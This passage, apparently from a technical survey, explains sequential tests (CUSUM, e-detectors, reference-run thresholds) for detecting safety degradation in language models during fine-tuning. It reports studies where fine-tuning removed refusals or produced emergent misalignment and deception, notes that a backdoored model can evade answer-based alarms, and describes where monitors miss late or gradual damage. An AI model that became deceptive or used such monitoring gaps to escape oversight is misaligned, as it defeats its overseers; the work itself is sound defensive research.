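For yes-or-no answers, CUSUM with a simulated threshold would also remain valid if the rate varied below 5%, because extra refusals can only delay its alarm. E-detectors are more useful when the scores are graded or their distribution is unfamiliar. Shin and colleagues used one to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from its points margins between 2010 and 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before any improvement was at most −1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

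### Unknown amounts of harm

If a bet is designed for a rate of 15% but the rate rises only to 8%, its wealth shrinks on average, just as CUSUM's statistic kept falling back to zero. The provider can instead divide each dollar among several bets. An average of e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the false-alarm guarantee is unchanged as long as the provider chooses the shares in advance. Picking whichever bet has done best so far would break the guarantee.

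The table shows how this affects the time to an alarm in the running example, with a threshold of 200,000. Each bet is the likelihood ratio for the rate in its heading, and the mixture splits its money equally among the three bets. The figure for a single bet is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the bet's growth rate. The figure for the mixture is the logarithm of the threshold plus log 3, divided by the growth rate of its best-performing bet.

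| True rate after the change | Bet for 8% | Bet for 15% | Bet for 40% | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,511 prompts | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 1,647 prompts |
| 15% | 282 | 174 | wealth shrinks | 189 |
| 40% | 72 | 33 | 22 | 24 |

The mixture is never much slower than the best single bet. That bet starts with only a third of the money, which lowers its log-wealth by log 3, or about 1.1, but its winnings soon make up the difference. Betting on 40% alone would be risky because it would miss a rise to 15%.

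Three bets leave gaps between the rates they target. Shin and colleagues give a method for choosing a larger set of bets that covers a whole range of rates, and they prove a bound on the delay. For any rate between 8% and 40%, the main term of their bound is about 43% larger than for a bet designed for the true rate. For a rise to 15%, that would be 249 prompts instead of 174.

Not knowing how safe the model was before the change also delays the alarm. If the provider knew the rate had been exactly 2%, it could use the likelihood ratio of 15% to 2%, which grows two and a half times as fast and would reach the threshold in about 67 prompts. But that alarm would also tend to sound at a steady rate of 7.5%, and would give more false alarms than intended at 4%, a rate the provider is willing to accept. With a limit of 5%, an alarm must allow for a safe model that complies exactly 5% of the time.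 Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound on the delay when the pre-change distribution is known only to belong to some class. For scores with a bounded range and a limit on their mean, they construct a detector that attains this bound.

### False alarms within a run

A large ARL can hide a high risk of early false alarms, but an e-detector controls that risk too. Suppose the provider stops at the alarm or at prompt m, whichever comes first. It has then staked at most m dollars, so its expected total is at most m. If the alarm has sounded, the total is at least A. Hence

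P(T ≤ m) ≤ m/A.

For a run of 2,000 prompts, A = 200,000 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The exponential approximation gave the same figure for an ARL of 200,000, but this bound does not require a steady compliance rate or a high threshold.

Ramdas proves a stronger form, in which the length of the run may depend on the data:

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/A for every stopping time σ.

Suppose a provider ends training early when the customer's task stops improving. If its safe runs last 1,200 prompts on average, at most 0.6% of them will have a false alarm. Conversely, any alarm that satisfies this inequality for every σ is an e-detector with a threshold. Alarms that guarantee only an ARL form a larger class.

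The extra protection makes it harder to detect damage at the start. Ramdas considers normally distributed observations whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with an ARL of 100. A rule that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation detects 39% of immediate changes at that observation, while no e-detector with a threshold of 100 can detect more than about 9% of them. However, the rule is slower to detect later changes, with a worst-case delay of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. A provider worried about the first few updates might accept this slower detection, but only if it could also tolerate false alarms in a tenth of its safe runs.

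The provider can shorten the delay somewhat by starting new bets less often. All 50 prompts at a checkpoint test the same model, so a change can only come between checkpoints, and one new bet per checkpoint is enough. Ramdas allows the right-hand side of the inequality to count something other than elapsed time, such as samples collected. Here it can count new bets, which number 40 per run instead of 2,000, so a threshold of 4,000 limits false alarms to 1%. The simple delay formula then gives 118 prompts instead of 174. The real reduction is smaller, because with a new bet at every prompt, the 50 bets started within a checkpoint would have added up.

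### When the baseline is unknown too

A provider may sometimes be unable to state a limit because the quantity it monitors has no natural safe value, and it may want to know only whether the quantity's distribution has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) describes alarms for this case. "Non-partitioned" means that the user doesn't divide the possible distributions into safe and harmful ones beforehand.

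Their alarm considers every distribution R that could have produced the whole stream without a change. For each R it places a fresh bet against R at every time step and adds up the winnings. It then takes the smallest total over all R:

Dₜ = inf_R Σ_{s≤t} M^R_{s:t},

where M^R_{s:t} is the value at time t of the bet against R that began at time s. The alarm sounds when D reaches A, that is, when every constant explanation has lost heavily. If there has been no change, one of the candidates is the true distribution, and D can't exceed the winnings against it. D is therefore an e-detector, with an ARL of at least A and P(T ≤ m) ≤ m/A. The observations need not be independent, and Saha and Ramdas work out a version for a chain in which each outcome depends on the one before.

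A second version controls the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited horizon. The bet that starts at time s receives a stake π_s instead of $1, and the stakes sum to at most $1. The total wealth across bets is then an e-process, so by Ville's inequality a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at or below α. Later bets must start with less money, which adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the change time.

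The same device works with a fixed limit, where its effect on detection delay is easier to see. Suppose the provider in the running example wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over an endless run. With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest, proportional to 1/(s log²(es)), it would take about 230 prompts to detect a jump to 15% halfway through the provider's 2,000-prompt run. Because the provider knows the run's length, it can instead stake 1/2,000 of a dollar on each prompt and use a threshold of 100, which detects the jump in 174 prompts. This is the same rule as staking $1 on each prompt with a threshold of 200,000.

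Not knowing the baseline can delay an alarm far more. When Saha and Ramdas tested yes-or-no data whose rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, a conservative version of their alarm took a median of 314 more observations to detect the change, compared with a benchmark of 132. Their alarm did better on normally distributed data whose mean rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations. It detected that change after an average of 17.3 more observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method and a theoretical benchmark of 13.8.

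Fine-tuning runs have much shorter baselines. Saha and Ramdas give a formula for predicting the delay in finite samples. For a jump from 5% to 15% halfway through the running example, with a threshold of 200,000, the formula predicts no alarm before the run ends. This is because the alarm must rule out every constant rate, including 12%, which is close to both the 15% seen since the jump and the 10% average for the whole run. By the last prompt, the log-evidence against 12% would be only about 4, but the threshold requires 12.2.

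Very early changes may be impossible to detect in this setting, whatever the method. An alarm that has never seen the safe model can't tell damage from an unusual but constant baseline. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the false-alarm probability over an unlimited horizon is at most α, the chance of ever detecting a change from P to Q after T observations is at most

(T · D(P‖Q) + log 2) / log(1/α).

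For a jump from 5% to 15% after one checkpoint of 50 prompts, with α = 1%, this is about 70%, even if monitoring continues forever. The provider can reduce the problem by testing the original model on a few hundred prompts before training begins. A limit such as 5% avoids the problem entirely, since a model that complies 15% of the time from the start already exceeds it.

### Which changes can be detected at all

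Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, establishes exactly which changes an alarm can detect. It assumes independent observations that follow one distribution before the change and another afterwards. Let 𝒫 be the set of harmless distributions and 𝒬 the set of harmful ones. A single alarm can detect every change from 𝒫 to 𝒬 if and only if there is a list of events B₁, B₂, …, each concerning a finite block of observations, such that every Q in 𝒬 satisfies

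Q(B_m) > sup_{P∈𝒫} P(B_m)

for at least one m. In words, every kind of harm must make some event on the list more probable than any harmless distribution could. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable.

Here, to "detect" means that the alarm has an ARL of at least γ, satisfies P(T ≤ n) ≤ n/γ for every n, and has a worst-case delay that becomes negligible compared with γ as γ grows. Ramdas shows that when the condition holds, a single e-detector has a delay that grows only like log γ for each Q. The construction turns each event on the list into a bet that wins when the event occurs, and divides the money among the bets. For the converse, if an alarm usually sounds sooner under Q than under any harmless distribution, the events can be taken from the alarm itself, such as "the alarm has sounded by prompt n".

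In the running example, it is enough to consider one event, the model complying with a single prompt. A safe model complies at most 5% of the time, so any rise above that rate is detectable in principle. Other problems need longer blocks of observations. Suppose a working sensor always gives the same reading, though nobody knows which, and a faulty one gives varying readings. Any single reading is consistent with a working sensor, so detecting a fault requires two different readings.

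The condition also rules out detection in some cases. If a backdoored model answers ordinary prompts with exactly the same probabilities as some safe model, no event involving those answers is more probable than under the safe model. An alarm based only on those answers therefore cannot detect the backdoor, however many prompts the provider uses.

Sometimes an alarm exists for each kind of harm separately, but no single alarm works for all of them. Ramdas gives an example using distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Each harmful distribution puts all its probability on some set of zero total length, while the harmless ones put at most a fixed fraction on any such set. Someone who knew the relevant set could bet on it, but there are too many such sets for a countable list to cover. When each observation has finitely many possible values, as with yes-or-no answers or grades from 1 to 5,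 a single alarm is enough if each kind of harm is detectable separately. One e-detector can then achieve the best possible growth rate against all of them at once, and the extra delay from not knowing the harm becomes negligible relative to the total delay as γ grows.

These results require the bound on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a case in which evidence of the change can't accumulate at any positive rate. If the only requirement is on the average run length (ARL), some rule still meets the ARL target almost exactly and has a worst-case delay of at most two observations.

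For a provider with a fixed number of prompts, the limits on delay at a particular threshold matter more. Ramdas proves that any alarm satisfying P(T ≤ n) ≤ n/γ has an average delay μ, for a change at the first observation, with

Γμ + log μ + 1 ≥ log γ,

where Γ is the best possible growth rate of log-wealth after the change. In the running example Γ is 0.070, and with γ = 200,000 the delay must be at least about 95 prompts for a rise to 15%. Shin and colleagues' upper bound for the e-detector that bets on 15% is about 213 prompts. Both figures assume that the rate jumps and then stays at 15%. If the damage builds up gradually over several checkpoints, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the upper bound on the delay no longer applies.

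## Telling harmful change from the change training is meant to cause

A false-alarm guarantee covers only runs that satisfy the null hypothesis, which is the alarm's definition of a harmless run. No fine-tuning run satisfies the simplest definition, which is that nothing has changed.

Very small changes can set off a sensitive test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) designed a test that customers can use to check whether a provider has quietly altered a model. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word), and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. With ten replies from each version of the model, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. LoRA changes were harder to detect with every method they tried. The test might therefore raise no alarm for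 a while during a LoRA run, but that would not be evidence that the model is safe.

A test for any change can also miss harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a classifier whose incoming data shifted, and tested whether the data kept following one distribution. When the data were harmful from the start, the evidence of change never grew, because the distribution stayed the same afterwards. When the data drifted slowly, the test responded similarly to harmless drift and to drift that ruined the classifier's accuracy.

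A better option is for the provider to choose a safety measure and set a tolerance, the amount by which that measure may worsen. Another is to compare the run with reference runs, which are past runs the provider knows to be benign. In the table, Pₜ is the distribution of the model's answers at time t, Rₜ is the model's average score on a measure of harm at that time, and the subscript 0 refers to the original model.

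| Null hypothesis | In symbols | What the provider needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Pₜ = P₀ for every t | The original model | Every training run violates it |
| A safety measure stays within a tolerance | Rₜ ≤ R₀ + ε for every t | A measure, a limit and graded answers | It ignores harm that the measure doesn't capture |
| The run resembles reference runs | The new run is exchangeable with the old ones | Many past runs known to be safe | A harmless but unusual task violates it |

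### Testing against a tolerance

The running example uses an absolute limit of 5% on the harmful-compliance rate, which isn't always practical. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6.2% of Guo and colleagues' harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so a 5% limit would set off the alarm on the original model. A provider may prefer to limit the increase over the original model's rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test for this kind of limit. They define the risk as the expected value of a bounded loss, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. Their running risk is its average up to time t,

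R̄ₜ = (R₁ + … + Rₜ)/t,

and their null hypothesis is that R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε for every t. Neither side of the inequality is known exactly, so the test uses a bound for each:

1. From a fixed sample of the original model's answers, compute an upper bound U on R₀ that is wrong with probability at most δ₀.
2. After each new answer, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The whole sequence of lower bounds must be correct at every t at once, except with probability at most δ₁.
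3. Raise the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the null hypothesis is true, Lₜ can exceed U + ε only if Lₜ is above the true running risk or U is below the true original risk. The chance that either bound ever fails is at most δ₀ + δ₁, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most δ₀ + δ₁. This limit holds however the distribution of the losses drifts over time.

Estimating the starting point makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 labelled examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk. Risk must rise by more than this margin plus the tolerance before the alarm fires, so a provider that can state an absolute limit should do so.

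One of their experiments also shows why the provider should define the tolerance by harm rather than by visible change. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it images that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. The alarm was set to tolerate a rise of 10 percentage points in the network's error rate. Only the shifted images consistently triggered it, though to a person they arguably looked the least damaged.

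### How an average hides late damage

The running risk has a serious drawback for fine-tuning. Suppose the model complies 2% of the time for the first 1,600 prompts and 15% of the time for the remaining 400. The running average at the end is

(1,600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.15)/2,000 = 4.6%.

The customer would receive a model with three times the acceptable compliance rate, yet the average has never exceeded 5%. An alarm that did not go off would be correct, because its null hypothesis still holds. At these rates, the average stays within the limit for the whole run if the damage begins after about prompt 1,540. If the damage begins halfway through the run, the average takes another 300 prompts to reach 5%, and the lower bound can exceed 5% only after that. An e-detector that bets on 15% would typically have raised the alarm 174 prompts after the damage began.

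An average makes more sense for a deployed model, where each answer may reach a user and a long safe period offsets a short bad one. During fine-tuning, nobody uses the intermediate checkpoints, so only the state of the model that the provider will release matters.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, put the limit on the risk at each moment instead:

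E[Xₜ | everything observed before t] ≤ ε for every t,

where Xₜ is the loss and ε is now the limit itself. This is the condition that the bets against safety already relied on, and it doesn't require independent observations. Timans and colleagues accumulate a single bet from the beginning, so their test is slower to detect late changes than an e-detector for the same hypothesis.

### When trusted grades are scarce

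All these tests rely on each answer being graded correctly. With thousands of answers to grade per run, the provider will probably use a judge model, which makes mistakes.

Two methods need no trusted grades after the alarm is set up. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. It uses labelled data to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones, then tracks how often the predictions exceed that cutoff. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if harmless cases do not exceed the cutoff more often, on average, than they did at the start. A fine-tuning customer could easily violate that condition. If the customer is training a model to write dialogue for villains, a judge may begin to mark harmless answers as harmful, causing false alarms.

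In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to fine-tuning, in which image classifiers keep updating their own weights while in use. They extend the running-risk test to a sequence of models and use each model's uncertainty in place of its error. Because updates can change the scale of that uncertainty, they reset the cutoff after each update, using the same 1,000 labelled images. Their condition is somewhat weaker than Amoukou and colleagues', since extra false positives do no harm if the cutoff misses at least as many real errors. In one test they set the learning rate so high that the model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards.

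Checking either condition requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. A few trusted grades at every checkpoint remove the need for it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each step as

η × (judge's average on ungraded answers) + (human average on graded answers) − η × (judge's average on graded answers).

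The last two terms correct the judge's bias. Suppose η = 1 and the judge marks 10% of 450 answers as compliant. On another 50 answers, the judge also marks 10%, but human graders mark 4%. The estimate is 10% + 4% − 10% = 4%. The estimate is correct on average for any judge, as long as the provider picks the graded answers at random and sets η using only earlier data. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, which delays detection but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove this and include a case with a language model as the judge.

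### A test of behavioural change in language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to fine-tuned language models directly. Their test gives the same prompt to the original model and a fine-tuned one, and scores both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the scores bᵢ and bᵢ′. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier batches, tries to tell the two models apart. Each batch multiplies the bettor's wealth by the betting score

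S = ∏ᵢ [1 + φ(bᵢ) − φ(bᵢ′)] / exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerance. The network's output stays between −½ and ½, so no factor can be negative.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the two models' score distributions. This distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If it is at most ε, the expected value of each factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The wealth is then an e-process, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

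Richter and colleagues ran their main experiment on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. They removed each model's safety behaviour by training it with LoRA on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers. They saved ten corrupted checkpoints per model and compared each one with its original, using prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and an automatic toxicity scorer. They repeated each comparison 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. The test detected nearly 80% of the changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and needed fewer prompts for those further away.

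To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but with only 24 repetitions per model, a single false alarm would give 4.2%. They also compared each of Llama's ten corrupted checkpoints with itself. Nine gave no false alarms, and one gave them in two of 24 repetitions (8%). These are too few repetitions to confirm a 5% limit, and the proof is better evidence for it.

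Both results come from the test with a tolerance of zero, which checks for any change in the toxicity scores. To try larger tolerances, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, including translation, mathematics and writing code. The test flagged all five models every time at the smallest tolerance, 0.0038, which is the distance between the original model and itself with different sampling settings. Detection rates fell as the tolerance rose towards the largest, 0.076, which is the distance between the original model and a version trained to refuse less.

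However, a model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences had moved further from the original than the uncensored model had, and it scored higher for toxicity. A provider that set its tolerance by the uncensored model would regard this customer's harmless-looking task as the more damaging of the two, and the toxicity scores support that judgment.

The tolerance is hard to set. A distance of 0.0038 has no obvious meaning for a customer, and for two corrupted checkpoints the estimated distance was still rising after Richter and colleagues had used all their prompts. The distance also treats improvement and deterioration alike, so a model that became much less toxic could trigger the alarm. A limit on the average score is easier to interpret and counts only changes for the worse.

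The test also compares two fixed models, whereas a model in training changes between checkpoints. The false-alarm proof can be extended to a changing model if each checkpoint stays within the tolerance, but the test would be worse at detecting damage. The network would learn from early answers, which contain little information about later damage. Dividing by exp(ε) would also reduce the bettor's wealth while the model was safe. At a tolerance of 0.0038, 1,000 prompts without a detectable difference would leave about two cents of the original dollar, and at 0.076 almost nothing. A provider would therefore need to restart the bets during the run, as an e-detector does.

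### Fresh prompts for a moving model

A tolerance guarantee can survive the dependence between successive checkpoints if the provider chooses its prompts properly.

Let r(θ) be the share of a large prompt collection with which a model with weights θ would comply. At checkpoint k, training has already fixed the weights θₖ. The provider then draws a prompt at random from the collection. Whatever happened earlier, the chance of a harmful answer is

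P(Xₜ = 1 | everything before prompt t) = r(θₖ).

If r(θₖ) is at most 5%, the expected multiplier of the next bet is at most 1. This doesn't depend on how θₖ relates to θₖ₋₁, so the weights can drift or jump, and training can even respond to earlier test results. The bound holds exactly if the provider draws from the whole collection each time. If the provider avoids repeats, the difference is negligible as long as the collection is much larger than the 2,000 prompts used. But nobody may train the model on the test prompts, because its answers to them would then no longer represent its behaviour elsewhere.

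The argument fails if the provider tests every checkpoint on the same small set of prompts. Suppose a model complies with 4% of the whole collection, and the provider chooses 50 prompts, of which the model complies with five. The chance of choosing a set with five or more such prompts is about 5%. If fine-tuning leaves the model's responses to the set unchanged, all 40 checkpoints give the same count, and the alarm treats 40 copies of one unlucky draw as 40 independent pieces of evidence. With a new bet at each checkpoint and a threshold of 4,000, which should limit false alarms to 1%, the alarm sounds at checkpoint 16. The real chance of a false alarm is about 5% for this model and about 10% for a model exactly at the 5% limit.

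A provider may still want a fixed set of questions, for instance because rates of emergent misalignment depend so much on which questions are asked. It can set a limit for that set alone, have the model generate new answers at each checkpoint, and place one bet on their average score. The guarantee then covers only those questions.

Richter and colleagues' pairing of answers suggests a way to keep the questions comparable without reusing them. The provider can give each fresh prompt to both the original model and the current checkpoint, then bet on the difference between the two scores. This also tests for an increase over the original model without a separate estimate of its starting rate, but it requires a second answer to every prompt.

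### Damage that builds up gradually

The compliance rate has jumped in the cases so far, but it can also climb a little at each checkpoint. The change then begins with the first update, long before the model is harmful. An alarm at that stage would be false, so we should measure the delay from when the rate first crosses the tolerance to when the alarm sounds, as Timans and colleagues define it.

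Suppose the rate rises in a straight line from 2% at the first checkpoint to 15% at the fortieth. It reaches 5% at checkpoint 10. The e-detector with one new bet per checkpoint and a threshold of 4,000 typically takes much longer to respond:

| Bet | Checkpoint of the alarm | Checkpoints since the rate reached 5% | Compliance rate at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 8% | 26 | 16 | 10.3% |
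| Designed for 15% | 31 | 21 | 12.0% |
| Equal mixture for 8%, 15% and 40% | 27 | 17 | 10.7% |

These figures assume that the model gives exactly the expected number of harmful answers at each checkpoint. The bet designed for a 15% rate loses money on average until the rate passes 9.2%, at about checkpoint 23, which is more than halfway through the run. A bet on a small rise starts to profit much sooner. The running average would also be a poor guide here, since it doesn't reach 5% until checkpoint 19.

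The alarm's delay is 16 checkpoints for gradual erosion, compared with two or three for a sudden jump to 15%. But the model is less harmful when the alarm detects gradual erosion, because its compliance rate is then 10.3%. For gradual erosion, the provider should therefore consider how far the rate has exceeded the limit as well as how long it has done so.

Timans and colleagues tested gradual change on an image classifier that had to recognise unfamiliar images. They raised the share of such images by five percentage points every 200 steps and set a 10% limit on the error rate. Comparing the running average error with the limit, without allowing for chance, produced many false alarms. Their betting test controlled false alarms but took longer to detect violations.

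### Comparing a run with earlier runs

A provider may want to monitor a quantity with no known safe limit. For example, activations, the values computed inside the network, drift even in benign runs. Reference runs can show how much drift is normal.

The provider records a score at every checkpoint of each reference run and keeps only the highest. If it has 99 runs, it sets the threshold at the largest of the 99 highest scores and raises the alarm if a new run exceeds it. Suppose the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that shuffling the 100 runs would not change their joint distribution. Its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is strictly the largest is at most

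1/(99 + 1) = 1%.

Each run counts as one observation, however many checkpoints it has, so the scores within it can depend on one another in any way. The score can also be a CUSUM statistic, which lets the alarm accumulate evidence across checkpoints. The method needs at least 99 reference runs to guarantee a false-alarm chance of 1% or less.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over the sets of reference runs the provider might have collected. A provider that calibrates once and then monitors thousands of jobs uses the same set for all of them. If the runs are independent and the scores have no ties, there is a 37% chance that its actual rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1%, the provider would need 299 reference runs.

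Exchangeability is a strong assumption for customer data. If all 99 reference runs were translation or sorting tasks and a new customer wanted a model that detects stereotypes, the new run could exceed the threshold because its subject is unfamiliar, and the 1% guarantee would no longer apply. Richter and colleagues found that a model trained partly on stereotype detection moved further in toxicity than one trained to refuse less. If every run on this task scored high, every one would trigger the alarm. Grouping reference runs by task would help, but the provider would need 99 runs for each group and would still have none for a new kind of task.

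The alarm can also miss real damage. Its threshold depends on the most extreme reference run, so a single bad choice can set it too high to be useful. If a provider included Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 5,000 Alpaca examples because the data were harmless, the threshold would be at least 44.8%, that run's final compliance rate, and the alarm would miss any damage below it. The provider must therefore choose reference runs by testing the models they produced.

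A tolerance avoids this problem with unfamiliar tasks, because the false-alarm guarantee holds for any fine-tuning task as long as the model stays below the limit on the test prompts. A tolerance is therefore the better null hypothesis for a harmful-compliance rate, where the provider can choose a limit.

### Simple thresholds and sequential tests

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) gave some support to simple calibrated thresholds in a comparison on text generation. The researchers monitored individual answers and conversations as they unfolded. At each step, a separate model estimated the probability that the text was correct or harmless. The simple monitors raised an alarm as soon as this probability fell below a fixed threshold. The researchers had calibrated that threshold on whole sequences, much as a provider would calibrate on reference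 runs.

The rival monitors, called e-valuators, estimated from past sequences how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a bad sequence than in a good one. This ratio is an e-process if the estimates are exact. One version used the usual threshold of 1/α, and the other calibrated its threshold on the highest value the ratio reached in each good sequence.

The simple thresholds gave earlier alarms in every comparison. On mathematics problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the e-valuators took much longer. They were also faster on two collections of harmful text, but they detected a larger share of the bad sequences in only one of them. An e-valuator detected more in the other.

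The delay figures count only the bad sequences that each monitor detected, so a monitor can look fast because it misses the difficult cases. This may explain part of the difference on the mathematics problems, where the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions overall. It can't explain the result for the collection in which the simple thresholds were both faster and more likely to detect harm.

This is weak evidence against e-detectors for fine-tuning. The e-valuators relied on estimated likelihood ratios, and on the Mistral solutions the version with the usual threshold gave more false alarms than it should have at the 5% and 10% levels. Betting against a 5% compliance rate requires no such estimate. Text sequences are also easy to collect in large numbers, while each reference run requires a complete fine-tuning job. A threshold on the latest score alone is slow to detect small rises, like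 Shewhart's rule.

A provider could use both methods and divide its 1% false-alarm allowance equally between them. Halving the allowance for the e-detector doubles its threshold, which delays detection of a jump to 15% by about ten prompts. The threshold based on reference runs would need 199 runs instead of 99. For a customer task unlike any of those runs, only the e-detector's 0.5% guarantee would still hold.

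## Test answers as warning signals

An e-detector can monitor any score between 0 and 1, so the provider still has to decide what to measure. The provider can ask each checkpoint questions and grade the answers, or calculate the probability that each checkpoint assigns to a set of safe answers. The table compares four statistics of this kind.

| Monitored statistic | What it detects | What it misses | Work per checkpoint |
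|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-compliance rate | Weaker refusals | Bad answers to innocent questions | One generated answer and one judgement per prompt |
| Emergent-misalignment score | Hostile or deceptive answers to questions far from the training task | Damage limited to refusals, or to topics outside the question set | Several answers per question, each graded for alignment and coherence |
| Hallucination rate | Forgotten or invented facts | Harmful answers that are factually correct | Short answers checked against a key, or longer ones graded by a judge |
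| Loss on stored safe answers | Safe answers becoming less probable | Harm on other prompts, and what the model writes instead | One pass through the model per stored answer, with no new text and no judge |

The same model can do well on one of these statistics and badly on another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the task that first produced emergent misalignment. The model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, against 99.0% for a copy trained on secure code. But it scored only 26.9% on a test of deception, against 50.0% for the copy. A provider that tracked only the harmful-compliance rate would have seen almost no damage.

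Most of the computation goes into generating and grading text. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested every checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, used 700 prompts with 512-token replies, or about 358,000 tokens for each model tested. Misalignment scores need repeated answers because a model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, generated 50 or 100 answers per question, so even their smallest set of 24 questions required at least 1,200 answers. At 512 tokens per reply, the 2,000 prompts in the running example would take about a million tokens. This amount of computation is one reason to monitor activations instead, as *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*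 (2026) proposes.

The loss on stored safe answers is much cheaper. For a harmful prompt uᵢ and a stored safe answer aᵢ, Entesari and Fazlyab define the degradation as

Δᵢ(θ) = log p_θ₀(aᵢ | uᵢ) − log p_θ(aᵢ | uᵢ),

where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. It is positive when fine-tuning has made the safe answer less probable. They use this quantity to correct the updates themselves, which roughly doubles the time per step because it requires an extra gradient. An alarm needs only the loss, and only at checkpoints. However, a model that has learned to refuse in different words will also show a higher loss. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that a fixed set of answers doesn't track what the current model would write.

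### How late misalignment appears

After an alarm, the provider can reload an earlier checkpoint, but this helps the customer only if the model had already learned the task by that checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein studied this timing by fine-tuning 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained nearly all of them twice, with different random seeds, and each time trained a matching copy on secure code.

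Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 sentence openings, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its copy, which happened by the end of seven of the 23 runs. For each of those seven runs, the table gives the last checkpoint without a significant difference.

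| Affected run, from Schreiber and Goldstein | Last safe step | Task learned by then | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 4 |

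By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein call misalignment avoidable in five of the seven runs, those in which the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint. Although misalignment came late in learning the task, it sometimes came early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after about a fifth of its training.

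If the provider keeps every checkpoint, the alarm can come quite late, as long as it sounds before the provider releases the model. Any delay until then wastes computing but does not lose the useful training. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that gives the alarm 32 steps. For its base version, the next checkpoint after the last safe one is the finished model.

The theory of e-detectors gives an estimate of how many answers an alarm would need. With eight checkpoints and one new bet at each, a threshold of 800 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. If the share of bad answers jumps from 5% to 15%, the alarm would take about 95 answers to sound. At 50 answers per checkpoint, it would typically sound at the second bad checkpoint, about ten steps after the last safe one, which is soon enough in five of the seven runs. At 200 answers per checkpoint, it would sound at the first bad one about 90% of the time.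 These are calculations for a hypothetical jump, since Schreiber and Goldstein did not run an alarm.

They also had two advantages over a provider. They picked each last safe checkpoint after seeing the whole run, and they could compare each model with a copy trained on a harmless version of the same data. A provider has no harmless version of a customer's dataset. "Safe" here means only that a test on 720 answers found no significant difference, and such a test could miss a small amount of misalignment.

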